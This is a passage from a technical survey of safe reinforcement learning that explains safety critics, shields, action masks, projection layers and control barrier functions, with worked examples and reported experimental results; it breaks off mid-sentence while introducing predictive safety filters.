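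These are strong results for a finished policy. During training, though, nothing blocks the policy's actions, so the method lacks the main advantage of a veto. Its guarantees also don't apply to neural networks, as Rao and colleagues acknowledge.

*Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert, 2025) keeps the switch and combines a worst-moment critic with a second critic that predicts how many steps the safety policy needs to return the system to a calm state. Both critics estimate a distribution of outcomes, and the program acts on the average of the worst tenth. The test systems were a pole balanced on a cart and a simulated drone. Both fail if the agent does nothing, so an emergency stop would not keep them safe.

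On the cart, the safety policy took over when the predicted recovery time rose above 70 steps and returned control when it fell below 30. The protected agent reached about 70% of its goals, compared with about 98% for an unprotected agent, partly because some goals lay close to the limits of the track. The protected agent made at most 27 mistakes in 500,000 steps of learning, and some runs had none. It made no mistakes but reached few goals with both thresholds at 30, while setting both to 70 let it reach more goals but made it fail far more often.

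Another option is to predict failure within a fixed number of steps. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) trains a critic to predict whether a four-legged robot will stay upright for the next $H$ steps. The labels come directly from recorded runs, much like those in intrinsic fear, so errors don't build up through a chain of predictions. A shield then corrects the action by projection.

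A robot trained on flat ground and tested in simulation under stronger pushes did better with a horizon of 25 steps, or half a second, than with one of 50. The longer horizon was harder to learn and made the robot too cautious, so looking further ahead has drawbacks even without discounting.

The horizon can also follow from the agent's own plans. Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, let the agent choose among options, which are behaviours that last several steps, such as driving to the next intersection. A learned critic estimates the chance that the whole option will be safe:

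$$P(\text{safe} \mid s,o) = \mathbb{E}\left[P(\text{safe} \mid s,a)\left(\beta(s') + (1-\beta(s'))\,P(\text{safe} \mid s',o)\right)\right].$$

Here $o$ is the option, $a$ is its next action and $\beta(s')$ is the chance that the option ends in the next state. The safety probabilities of the steps multiply, so an option of 30 steps that are each 99% safe is only 74% safe. If every option ends within $N$ steps, repeating the calculation gives the exact answer within $N$ rounds, without a discount factor.

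This also avoids SQRL's problem of choosing which policy the critic should evaluate. Each option's behaviour is fixed, so its safety doesn't depend on which options the agent prefers. The program multiplies the agent's preference for each option by that option's estimated safety, which makes dangerous options less likely but doesn't forbid them.

Ascari and colleagues tested the method in a grid city with pedestrians. In one map, the agent involuntarily repeated its last move 30% of the time, so it had to allow for being unable to stop. Compared with a shield that checked one step at a time, a critic that learned alongside the policy reduced violations by 75%, and a pre-trained critic reduced them by 98%.

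The method still needs hand-written rules to determine whether a single step is safe, and the experiments assumed correct rules and perfect sensors. It also checks safety only up to the end of the current option, so a car that reaches the intersection safely but too fast to stop for whatever is beyond it would count as safe.

### Errors on unfamiliar actions

Every learned critic is least reliable for actions that its data don't cover, and a filter that searches for actions that pass can make this worse. Suppose every available action has a true risk of 0.3, and the critic's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.1. A single action then scores below a threshold of 0.1 about 2% of the time. If a filter like SQRL's tries 20 candidates, the chance that at least one passes by mistake is 37%. Recovery RL is less exposed to this problem because it checks one proposal and hands control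 to the recovery policy if the critic rejects it. Its task policy can still drift toward actions that the critic wrongly approves, since its proposals are carried out only when the critic approves them.

*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, which Bharadhwaj and colleagues published in 2021, deals with such errors by overestimating risk on purpose. During training, the program raises the critic's scores for actions that the current policy would choose and lowers them for actions in the recorded data. Familiar actions are affected by both changes, which roughly cancel out, while unfamiliar ones end up with a higher score. The program then draws actions until one passes the threshold. The paper proves that, with high probability, the discounted chance of failure after each policy update is at most

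$$\chi + \zeta + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2} - \frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

Here $\chi$ is the failure rate the designer will accept, $\zeta$ is an allowance for limited data, and $\Delta$ is the average amount by which the critic overestimates risk. The fraction is the same as in CPO's bound and just as loose, which matters even more here because a bound on a probability is useless above 1. The experimental results are a better reason to use the method. In simulated navigation, manipulation and walking tasks, it had far fewer failures during training than earlier methods, with competitive task performance.

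Training several critics is another way to guard against errors. Recovery RL trains two and uses the higher risk estimate. Ju and colleagues train a larger group and average its most pessimistic estimates, which lowers the predicted safety in unfamiliar situations and so gives an earlier warning. However, their safeguard makes a smaller correction when the critics disagree.

Disagreement between the critics may be more useful as a separate warning signal. In the cart experiments, Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues found that every mistake happened after the safety policy had taken over. A typical failure followed a sharp rise in disagreement, which suggests that the safety policy had little training in those states. They propose switching control when disagreement rises, but have not yet tested this.

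A pessimistic critic is more likely to reject safe actions. This error is harder to correct than approving an unsafe action, because the agent never takes the rejected action and so never finds out that it was safe, whereas a wrong approval leads to a failure that becomes training data. SQRL counters this during pre-training by choosing actions that score just below the threshold, where experience is most useful for finding the boundary. Even so, its policy for the robot hand could be too cautious, dropping the cube less often but also doing worse at turning it.

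## Shields and action masks computed from a model

A shield uses a model of the environment and a written rule to determine in advance which actions are dangerous. It can therefore protect the agent starting with its first action, whereas a safety critic has to learn from failures. But someone has to supply the model, and the protection fails wherever the model is wrong.

### From a written rule to a list of allowed actions

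The standard construction for reinforcement learning comes from Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*. The designer writes the rule in temporal logic, which extends ordinary logic with operators such as $G$ ("always") and $X$ ("at the next step"). One of their examples is a water tank that must never overflow or run dry, with a valve that must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The valve rule depends on history, so a list of forbidden water levels could not express it. The shield then takes four steps to build:

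1. A program translates the rule into an automaton, a small machine that reads each step and remembers just enough to detect a violation.
2. The designer supplies an abstraction, a coarse model with finitely many states. It lists what might follow each action but needs no probabilities.
3. The program combines the two, so that each state records both the situation and the automaton's memory.
4. The program treats the result as a game in which the environment always makes the worst possible move. It removes every state from which the environment can force a violation, and allows only actions that cannot lead to a removed state.

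The last step is to run the elimination procedure for finding the largest invariant set on the combined states, of which the tank has 602. The finished shield stops the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because an open valve can add 2 litres per second for three seconds and the tank overflows at 100.

A smaller example shows the whole calculation. A grid has six cells in a row, with a wall at each end. Cells 3, 4 and 5 are hot, and a robot must never spend three steps in a row on hot floor:

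$$G\,\neg(\text{hot} \wedge X\,\text{hot} \wedge XX\,\text{hot}).$$

The robot can move left, stay or move right. The floor slopes, so moving right may carry it one or two cells.

The automaton only has to count consecutive hot steps. Combined with the grid, it gives nine states: the three cool cells with a count of 0, and each hot cell with a count of 1 or 2. The robot is in trouble in just one of them, cell 4 with a count of 2. Moving left or staying breaks the rule at once, and moving right may carry it only as far as cell 5. Removing that state leaves these actions:

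| Cell | Hot steps so far | Allowed actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 or 6 | 0 | Left, stay, right |
| 3 | 1 | Left, stay |
| 3 | 2 | Left |
| 4 | 1 | Left, right |
| 5 | 1 | Stay, right |
| 5 | 2 | Right |

The allowed actions in cell 3 depend on the count, so the shield needs the robot's recent history as well as its position. The robot can cross the hot floor if its move from cell 2 happens to carry it to cell 4. If it lands in cell 3, it has to go back and try again.

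Alshiekh and colleagues prove that such a shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the abstraction, that action could lead to a violation whatever the agent does next. The shield can therefore block actions that are safe in the real environment. For example, if the slope always carried the robot two cells, moving right from cell 3 would be harmless, but the shield would still block it.

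### Filtering before or after the choice

A pre-shield can use the same table to list the agent's options, and a post-shield can use it to check the action the agent proposes. A post-shield can protect a trained policy that has no input for a list of actions. During training, however, the designer has to decide what the agent should learn about a proposal that the shield overruled.

Alshiekh and colleagues offer two ways to handle a proposed action that the shield replaces. The program can punish the proposed action, so that the agent learns to avoid it without ever having taken it. Or it can credit the proposal with the reward that the replacement earned, but then the agent may go on proposing forbidden actions indefinitely. Neither method guarantees that the final policy is safe without the shield, so the shield has to stay in place after training. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*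 recommends crediting the reward to the action that the shield executed, so that actions stay linked to their results.

The agent may also need the shield's memory as an input. In cell 3, staying is possible after one hot step but not after two, and an agent that receives only its position cannot tell these situations apart.

### Allowing a small risk

A worst-case shield treats an event with a one-in-a-million chance the same as one with a 50% chance. Suppose the slope carries the robot two cells in 90% of its moves to the right and one cell in the rest. If the robot keeps moving right from cell 3 after one hot step, it breaks the rule only when its next two moves each carry it one cell. The chance of that is $0.1 \times 0.1$, or 1%.

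A probabilistic shield can allow this move. It permits an action $a$ in state $s$ if

$$P_{\min}(\text{violation within } h \text{ steps} \mid s,a) \le \epsilon,$$

where $P_{\min}$ is the chance of a violation if the agent takes $a$ and then acts as safely as it can. A program finds this number by working backwards from the last step, in time proportional to the number of states, actions and steps. The horizon $h$ has to be finite in many systems, because over unlimited time even a tiny recurring risk becomes a certainty.

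*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* tests the idea on a simulated delivery drone that a gust blows off course 5% of the time. When the shield allowed no risk over 20 steps, the drone took a long way round the buildings and earned less reward. When the shield allowed a 3% or 5% risk, the drone flew between the buildings but kept slightly farther from them than an unshielded drone did. It also learned faster and earned more reward than either the unshielded drone or the drone allowed no risk.

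Such a shield allows more total risk than its threshold suggests, because it does not count the risks the agent has already taken. Each risky crossing of the hot floor has a 1% chance of a violation, so a shield with a 5% limit approves every crossing, no matter how many came before. A shield that tracked past risks would avoid this, but it is harder to compute and tends to be more cautious.

The agent can also reach a state where no action meets the limit. In cell 4 with a count of 2, even the safest action has a 10% risk. The shield then needs a fallback, such as allowing only that action.

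A shield can fail to keep the agent safe if its horizon is too short. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) includes a task in which the agent chooses between two roads and then follows its choice for 100 steps. With a horizon of 75 steps or fewer, the agent took the more rewarding road, and 40% of its episodes were unsafe. With a horizon of 100, it took the safe road every time, and its reward fell from 9.57 to 5.12. In another task, with checkpoints near a gravity well, lengthening the horizon from 6 steps to 200 reduced unsafe episodes from 47% to 1.5% and the reward from 24.6 to 1.2.

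### A risk budget for the whole episode

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) prevents small risks from adding up by giving each step its own limit $\epsilon_t$ and requiring these limits to sum to at most the overall limit $\epsilon$. Splitting the overall limit evenly is simple but too restrictive. With an overall limit of 5% over 100 steps, each step gets 0.05%, which rules out even one of the robot's 1% crossings, although the overall limit would allow five. In practice, the method tracks how much of the overall limit remains and subtracts only the risk of an immediate violation at each step.

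Like Recovery RL, RECREG has a task policy and a backup policy. But Recovery RL's critic evaluates the two acting together, so a reckless task policy can make a harmless action look dangerous. RECREG instead estimates how risky an action would be if the backup policy acted from then on, so its shield blocks fewer actions unnecessarily as the backup policy improves.

With exact knowledge of the environment, this guarantees the overall limit from the start of training. Goodall and Belardinelli compared this version with ProbShield, the earlier method from le Court and colleagues, which divides its risk budget among the possible next states:

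| Task | Required chance of safety | RECREG: return, safety | ProbShield: return, safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 0.96 | −21.4, 0.951 | −26.0, 0.990 |
| Bridge crossing | 0.95 | 1.00, 1.000 | 0.93, 0.978 |
| Colour bomb | 0.99 | 26.3, 0.997 | 19.0, 0.985 |
| Mini Pac-Man | 0.99 | 0.995, 0.997 | 0.966, 0.993 |

RECREG obtained more reward on all four tasks. Each method fell slightly short of the required safety on one task, which Goodall and Belardinelli attribute to measurement error. In theory, ProbShield preserves the best policy, but every action must also specify how to divide the budget, which makes learning harder.

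### Learning the model, or doing without one

RECREG also has two modes for an unknown environment. One estimates the transition probabilities by counting, and the other learns the risk of each action directly. The guarantee for the counting mode requires the agent to try every action in every state about

$$\left(\frac{H}{\epsilon'}\right)^2 |S|$$

times, leaving out a constant and a logarithm. Here $H$ is the horizon, $\epsilon'$ is the tolerated error in the risk and $|S|$ is the number of states. With a horizon of 20, an error of 0.01 and 100 states, that comes to 400 million tries of each action, including the fatal ones. The guarantee therefore says little about safety during learning.

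The experimental results are stronger than the theoretical ones. In small grid worlds and similar tasks, both modes met the required safety level by the end of training in almost every case. Goodall and Belardinelli also combined RECREG with a learned neural model of the Atari game Seaquest, where a submarine rescues divers. One rule required the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. RECREG earned more reward than two other methods designed to limit violations, and kept its violation rate low.

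Brorholt and colleagues assume the designer knows which states can follow each action but not how likely each one is. The program counts how often each state follows each action, and every 1,000 episodes it turns the counts into a range for each probability and recomputes the shield. A robust shield uses the worst value in each range, and an optimistic one uses the best. If an action's estimated risk is between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, the robust shield blocks the action and the optimistic one allows it.

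The robust version blocks some actions only because the agent has little data on them, and while they are blocked the agent gathers no more. The algorithm therefore exempts the agent's random exploratory moves, 5% of all steps, from the shield. When Brorholt and colleagues restricted exploration to permitted actions, the agent eventually stopped trying new actions once the shield had found an acceptable route. This made little difference in some tasks, but in two of the five the agent missed better routes.

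This solution leaves the agent unprotected for about five steps in a 100-step episode. But strict caution can also be counterproductive. In an aircraft task, the robust shield kept the agent on an imperfect early route that looked safe mainly because the agent had explored it most.

In most of the five tasks, the adaptive shield led to about as many violations during training as a shield computed from the true probabilities. In the gravity well task, the final policies trained with either shield were unsafe in about 4% of episodes, but the one trained with the adaptive shield earned a reward of 8.3, compared with 19.9 for the other. An agent with no shield earned 30.4 and was unsafe in 99% of episodes.

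Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025), in *PROSH*, dispense with the model altogether. Their method, ProSh, limits expected cost, as in a CMDP, and attaches a remaining budget $x$ to each state. A learned critic estimates the lowest future cost achievable after each action. If the policy's proposed mix of actions has an expected cost $C$ above the budget, the shield switches to the safest known action with probability

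$$\lambda = \frac{C - x}{C - C_{\text{safe}}},$$

where $C_{\text{safe}}$ is the expected cost of that safest action. (This version leaves out discounting.) With a budget of 5, a proposed cost of 8 and a safest cost of 2, $\lambda$ is 0.5 and the expected cost falls to exactly 5.

Sometimes the best policy under a cost budget is to take a risky action only part of the time. ProSh allows this, whereas a shield that forbids any action over budget would always block the risky action.

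ProSh's guarantee depends on the critic's accuracy. If the critic's largest error is $\Delta$, the expected cost can exceed the budget by up to $2\Delta/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, an error of 0.1 allows an excess of up to 20, while the budgets in the experiments were 5 and 10. The proof that ProSh can reach the best permitted reward covers only deterministic environments.

ProSh's measured safety was much better than this bound. On two running tasks from the Safety Gymnasium benchmark, it stayed under budget throughout training, and on two circling tasks it did so after a short initial period. On two harder navigation tasks, its average cost stayed below the limit but varied between runs, while CPO earned more reward but exceeded the limit. Each result comes from three training runs. ProSh is in effect a safety critic with a budget, and like other learned critics, it is less reliable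 early in training, before its estimates are accurate.

### Masking inside the learning algorithm

When a pre-shield supplies a list of allowed actions, the learning algorithm must use it consistently. A policy network gives each action a score, called a logit, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The program sets the logit of every forbidden action to minus infinity before this conversion. If the original probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the first action is forbidden, the other two become 0.6 and 0.4.

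The update must use the same masked probabilities. Suppose the agent takes the second action and it turns out well. The update then changes the three logits in proportion to

$$(0,\ 1-0.6,\ -0.4) = (0,\ 0.4,\ -0.4).$$

The forbidden action's logit receives no update. If the program had masked the choice but computed the update from the original probabilities, the changes would have been $(-0.5,\ 0.7,\ -0.2)$. The program would then have lowered the forbidden action's score because of an outcome unrelated to that action. Huang and Ontañón proved in 2020 that the masked update is a correct policy gradient, and later work relies on this result. Stappert, Lutz and colleagues explain in *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (2025) that masking therefore changes how the policy learns as well as which actions it can take.

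Q-learning and DQN need the mask in two places. The agent must choose among allowed actions, and the training target must take its maximum over allowed actions as well:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a' \in A_{\text{safe}}(s')} Q(s',a').$$

Suppose the next state has a forbidden action with an estimated value of 20 and two allowed actions with values of 5 and 3. With no immediate reward and $\gamma = 0.9$, the correct target is $0.9 \times 5 = 4.5$, but a maximum that includes the forbidden action gives $0.9 \times 20 = 18$. The agent never takes the forbidden action, so it never gets the data to correct the estimate of 20, and the error spreads to every state that leads there.

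Continuous actions need a different calculation. The ray and generator masks of Stolz and colleagues map the policy's output into the safe set by a fixed formula in each state. The learner can treat this mapping as part of the environment and leave its update unchanged. Their distributional mask is harder to compute, because the program must divide by the total probability of the safe actions:

$$\pi_{\text{mask}}(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\int_{A_{\text{safe}}(s)} \pi(a' \mid s)\,da'}.$$

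The integral is easy to compute for a single action and a simple interval, but it usually has no simple formula for a robot with many joints and an irregular safe set, so the program has to approximate it.

### Why agents trained without masks lose useful actions

Agents often learn much worse without masks, and the correctness of the gradient does not explain why. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to actions that are useful in only a few places. In a long corridor, the action "descend" achieves nothing, so training keeps lowering its probability. Because the network uses the same weights for corridors and staircases, the probability also falls at the staircase before the agent has reached it.

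They prove that, under certain conditions, the probability of such an action at its first useful state is at most

$$\frac{e^{-K}}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of actions and $K$ is the total suppression so far. With 43 actions, the probability starts at about 0.023, and by $K = 5$ it is below 0.0002. A bonus for randomness sets a floor under this decline but doesn't prevent it. The proof assumes fixed features with a trainable last layer, but the experiments used full networks. In Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions, the probability of descending at a staircase fell below 0.0001 within 50 million frames. With masks, it stayed between about 0.5 and 1.

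The unmasked agent eventually recovered, reaching a return of 43.9 with the best of three network designs, compared with 45.6 for the masked agent. But the masked agent had learned nothing about when an action was valid, and its return fell to −0.9 when the researchers removed the masks.

Their remedy is to train an extra output that predicts which actions are valid, then use its predictions as masks at deployment. This gave a return of 43.2, about the same as training without masks. The gain is modest in a game where a wrong action only wastes a turn. It matters more where wrong actions do damage, because training without masks is then too dangerous. The predictor was about 99% accurate, but that offers limited reassurance about safety. If the errors are spread evenly over 43 actions, the mask has a wrong entry every two or three steps.

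### Masks that learn to read the situation

A program cannot use a table of allowed actions, even a correct one, unless it can identify which row applies. *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Han, Dastani and Wang, 2026) addresses this problem for agents that receive images. The designer writes down the rules and the conditions for each action. In Sudoku, for example, a number may go in a cell only if the same row and column don't already contain it. A network learns to turn the image into a list of facts, such as which number is in which cell.

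The only training signal is whether a step broke a rule, so nobody has to label every digit. A logical circuit gives zero probability to impossible descriptions, such as two numbers in one cell. The program takes the most likely description that remains and masks every action whose condition fails.

On 5-by-5 Sudoku boards made from handwritten digits, the new method broke the rules in 2.5% of episodes, compared with 54% for a method that learns softer masks and 100% for both ordinary PPO and PPO with a Lagrange multiplier. The two PPO methods were at a disadvantage because they had no access to the conditions for each action. The new method's agent must still make some illegal moves before its network learns to read the board, and a misread digit can later cause a forbidden action to be allowed. These errors are acceptable in Sudoku, but much less so in tasks where one wrong move is fatal.

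### What the model costs

The number of states in a model grows very quickly. One vehicle on a 10-by-10 grid has 100 possible positions, and five vehicles have ten billion combinations of positions. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports that current methods can handle billions of states. Rules with memory also enlarge the model. The automaton for Seaquest's 30-step deadline has 31 states, so it can multiply the model's size by 31. Designers must keep the positions of nearby vehicles in the model, but they can often leave out features that don't affect safety, such as a drone's destination, and train an ordinary network on the rest of the task.

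The abstraction must also be sound, meaning that it includes everything that could cause a violation. Suppose the robot's wheels sometimes spin and it fails to move, but the abstraction omits this possibility. In cell 3 after two hot steps, the shield allows only a move to the left. If the wheels spin, the robot spends a third step on hot floor and breaks the rule, even though the shield allowed the move. The proof by Alshiekh and colleagues covers only environments that behave as the abstraction allows.

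Adding wheel spin to the model restores the guarantee, but it also makes the far side unreachable, however rarely the wheels spin. Every hot cell is now off limits because the wheels might spin twice in a row. The robot can't even move right from cell 1, since it might slide to cell 3.

A mask can also exclude the best policy when it encodes ordinary expertise instead of a safety rule. Stappert and colleagues trained agents to reorder stock, using masks based on a standard rule of thumb for how much to order. The masks reduced total costs when a lost sale cost four times as much as holding an item, but the rule of thumb was a poor guide when the two costs were equal. In that case, with uncertain delivery times, the average cost was 3.27 without a mask and 3.56 and 3.79 with the two masks.

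However, removing the mask can also make an agent fail. In another of their tasks, an agent could switch off air conditioning three times a day to keep electricity use below a limit. Without a mask, it failed in every test, even with perfect forecasts. With a mask that allowed switching off only when predicted demand was high, it succeeded every time when the forecasts were perfect and in 61% of tests when they were moderately noisy. With a looser mask, which allowed switching off at about half that level of demand, it failed every time.

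## Projection onto the nearest safe action

For continuous actions such as torques, designers often correct unsafe proposals by projection, usually with squared distance as the measure of closeness. If $a_\pi$ is the proposal, the safeguard executes

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\ \tfrac12\lVert a - a_\pi\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to the safety constraints in state } s.$$

The projection is usually easy to compute. If the constraints are linear in the action, it is a quadratic program, which standard software solves quickly. It is harder to find constraints that account for where an action leads, including actions that are safe now and fatal later. A network can learn them from recorded steps, an engineer can derive them from a barrier function, a planner can search ahead for a way to safety, or a program can compute the whole set of safe states.

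### A safety layer learned from single steps

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, assume that the agent can measure a safety signal $z(s)$, such as a temperature or a position, which must stay at or below a limit $z_{\max}$. A network $g(s)$ learns how strongly each part of the action changes the signal:

$$z(s') \approx z(s) + g(s)^\top a.$$

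The network can be complicated in the state, but the prediction is linear in the action, so the correction has an exact formula. Take one constraint that the proposal would break. The Lagrangian of the correction problem is

$$\tfrac12\lVert a - a_\pi\rVert^2 + \lambda\left(z(s) + g^\top a - z_{\max}\right).$$

Setting its derivative with respect to $a$ to zero gives $a = a_\pi - \lambda g$. The correction therefore falls mostly on the parts of the action that affect the signal most. The nearest safe action lies exactly on the limit, and substituting $a$ into $z(s) + g^\top a = z_{\max}$ gives

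$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\ \frac{g^\top a_\pi + z(s) - z_{\max}}{g^\top g}\right).$$

The maximum leaves safe proposals unchanged. (This $\lambda$ is computed afresh at every step, unlike the slowly adjusted multiplier in constrained training.)

For the robot at position 9.4 with a drop beyond 10, the signal is the position. If the disturbance averages zero, a well-trained network outputs $g = 1$. A proposed move of 0.9 gives $\lambda = 0.9 + 9.4 - 10 = 0.3$, so the layer executes 0.6. A push of 0.1 would then carry the robot to 10.1, over the edge. Because the network predicts the average outcome, the designer has to add a margin for the disturbance. With the limit at 9.9, $\lambda$ is 0.4 and the layer correctly executes 0.5. If the network had instead learned a slope of 0.8, the layer would execute 0.625, and the robot would go over the edge even without a push.

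With several constraints, the layer computes $\lambda$ for each and applies only the largest correction. This is exact if at most one constraint is active, but it can fail in a corner, where more than one is. For example, if both coordinates of a move must stay below 0.5 and the policy proposes (0.9, 0.8), the layer executes (0.5, 0.8), which still violates the second limit. Dalal and colleagues saw no problems near corners in their tests. A general quadratic program solver would handle both constraints but require more computation.

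Momentum is a bigger problem because the linear model has no term for drift, so it predicts that the signal won't change if the action is zero. For a car whose action is its acceleration, the layer would allow coasting at 20 metres per second until the car had crossed the limit. The designer would have to place that limit at least 40 metres from the wall, which is far too cautious for a car moving at walking pace. The method suits systems whose actions have mostly short-term effects, as the paper acknowledges.

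The experiments used four simulated tasks. In two, the agent set a ball's velocity directly, and in the other two it steered a spaceship by thrust. The limits included small margins, such as 0.05 in a corridor of width 1. For each task, the network first trained on 1,000 episodes of random actions, and an episode ended if the agent broke a constraint. The layer then corrected the actions chosen by DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), the predecessor of TD3.

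Across ten training runs per task, the protected agent never broke a constraint. DDPG with a reward penalty near the walls broke constraints in a significant share of episodes at all six penalty margins tested. In the spaceship tasks, only the protected agent learned a good policy, because every crash sent the others back to the start before they found the target. This count of zero violations excludes the random episodes used for pre-training. It also comes from evaluation episodes run between training episodes. Evaluation episodes usually run without exploration noise, and if these did, the result is weaker evidence of safety during exploration.

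Test error can be a misleading measure of how well such a network will work in a safety layer. Training on episodes that each repeated a single random action gave more accurate predictions but a worse safety layer than training on data with a new random action at every step. The layer has to predict the effects of actions that smooth trajectories may never contain.

The designer needs a measurable signal, varied recorded data and a sensible margin. Computing the correction takes a few multiplications. The proof covers the correction formula but not the learned model, which may be why surveys differ on whether the method has a guarantee. The proof also assumes that a safe action exists. If none does, the formula can return a torque that the motor cannot produce.

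### Control barrier functions

A barrier function $h(s)$, which is negative outside the safe set, can build foresight into the constraint. Every action must satisfy

$$\dot h(s,a) \ge -\alpha(h(s)).$$

Here $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes under action $a$, and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. $h$ can fall quickly far from the boundary but cannot fall at the boundary, so the system cannot leave the safe set.

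The choice of $h$ matters a great deal. For the car, the distance $d$ to the wall looks natural but doesn't work, because its rate of change is minus the speed, whatever the brakes do at that instant. Subtracting the stopping distance gives a better barrier:

$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{10}, \qquad \dot h = -v\left(1 + \frac{a}{5}\right),$$

where $v$ is the speed and $a$ the acceleration, with full braking at $a = -5$. With $\alpha(h) = h$ and a speed of 20, the condition allows no acceleration at 60 metres from the wall. It requires half braking at 50 metres and full braking at 40. Full braking gives $\dot h = 0$, so a permitted action exists everywhere in the safe set. That is what makes $h$ a valid control barrier function.

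For dynamics of the form $\dot s = f(s) + B(s)a$, called control-affine, the correction is again a quadratic program:

$$\min_a\ \lVert a - a_\pi\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \nabla h(s)^\top\left(f(s) + B(s)a\right) \ge -\alpha(h(s)).$$

With one barrier and no limits on the action, the solution has the same form as the safety layer's, but the constraint comes from known dynamics and a function that already accounts for the future.

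Digital controllers act in steps, so they often use the condition $h(s_{t+1}) \ge (1-\eta)\,h(s_t)$, with $\eta$ between 0 and 1. For the robot near the drop, $h = 10 - x = 0.6$. If we allow for the worst push, the condition becomes $a \le 0.6\eta - 0.1$. With $\eta = 1$ the robot may move by 0.5, as in ordinary projection. With $\eta = 0.5$ it may move by only 0.2, so it slows down as it approaches the edge.

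Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions*, combined this filter with a dynamics model that improves during training. The designer supplies a rough model, and a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives both an estimate and its uncertainty, learns what the rough model leaves out. The filter subtracts a multiple of this uncertainty from the predicted $h$, so the safety margin is largest where data are scarce.

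It also includes a slack variable $\epsilon \ge 0$, which relaxes the barrier condition at a penalty of around $10^{12}$ per unit. If a safe action exists, $\epsilon$ stays at zero. Otherwise the filter picks the action that violates the condition least. As long as $\epsilon$ never exceeds some maximum $\epsilon_{\max}$, the system stays in the slightly larger set where $h \ge -\epsilon_{\max}/\eta$. This is useful only if the designer left a buffer between $h = 0$ and real harm.

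The paper proves that the system stays in the safe set with probability $1-\delta$, provided that $\epsilon$ is zero throughout. This guarantee requires the uncertainty bounds to hold at every step. The paper's example uses bounds of two standard deviations, which give 95% confidence at a single point. If errors were independent, all the bounds would hold over 100 steps only 0.6% of the time, though the system does not necessarily leave the safe set when a bound fails.

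In one experiment, the agent had to keep a pendulum within one radian of upright, using a model that overstated the pendulum's mass and length by 40% each. The filtered agents never left the safe region, while the unfiltered ones left it by a wide margin. In another, the agent controlled the fourth of five cars in a line and had to stay at least 2 metres from its neighbours. Without the filter, almost all trials had collisions, even late in training. The filtered agents had no collisions, even when trained with a version of DDPG that never learned to drive well.

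The filter also influenced what the agent learned. A second network learned the sum of earlier corrections and added it to each new proposal, so the agent improved its policy using the actions the system had executed. In the pendulum trials shown in the paper, the final policies needed no correction.

The Gaussian process is the slow part of the method because its computing time grows with the cube of the number of data points, so Cheng and colleagues kept only the latest 1,000 or so. They also acknowledge that finding a valid $h$ is hard, and their method assumes one is already available.

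### Training with a barrier, then removing it

Some robots lack the computing power or accurate state estimates to run a filter once deployed. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) therefore filters actions only during training in simulation. It also adds a penalty to the reward when a proposed action needs correction, so that the policy learns to avoid such actions.

They tested the parts separately on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal among obstacles. The figures are success rates in 1,000 random test environments:

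| Training | Filter kept in use | Filter removed |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | – | 91.9% |
| Neither | – | 51.4% |

When tested without the filter, an agent that had trained with only the filter did worse than one that had never used it. The penalty accounts for nearly all of the final policy's safety. Adding the filter to the penalty during training improved the result of this test by less than a percentage point, or by about four points when random disturbances affected the robot. The filter was mainly useful for preventing collisions during training.

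The method also worked on a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot. The barrier used a much simplified model of the robot. For obstacle avoidance, it treated the body as a point moving at a chosen velocity, and for stairs, it modelled only the motion of the swinging foot. Without the filter, the robot steered around obstacles even when commanded to walk into them. It also climbed steps 0.3 metres high, where a robot trained without the barrier caught its feet and stumbled. Nothing guarantees this behaviour without the filter, however, and on the simpler navigation task the filterless policy still failed in 7% of environments.

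### Learning the dynamics before exploration

*CAPSULE* (Narava, Verma and colleagues, 2026) addresses the need for known dynamics by training an ensemble of networks on a million recorded steps before the agent starts exploring. The networks learn control-affine dynamics, and each predicts the change in state and the size of its random variation. The filter uses the average prediction with a margin for uncertainty, and includes a slack variable for states with no safe action.

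On three simulated walking and running robots with speed limits, CAPSULE had substantially fewer violations than three constrained-training methods and earned comparable reward over a million steps and five runs. In the hopping task, one of the constrained-training methods earned more reward, largely by breaking the speed limit. CAPSULE still had some violations, even though the paper describes its constraints as hard.

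Two details of the published formulas may matter. The margin averages the networks' estimates of random variation but leaves out disagreement between the networks, which is the usual sign that a state is unfamiliar. The formula also subtracts the margin from the predicted state instead of from $h$. If $h$ is the speed limit minus the speed, subtracting the margin lowers the predicted speed, which makes the action look safer and loosens the constraint. Cheng and colleagues avoid this by subtracting the uncertainty from $h$.

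### Predictive safety filters

A predictive safety filter doesn't need a barrier for the whole safe set. Instead, it looks for a plan that begins as close as possible to the proposed action and ends somewhere known to be safe. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, formulate the search as

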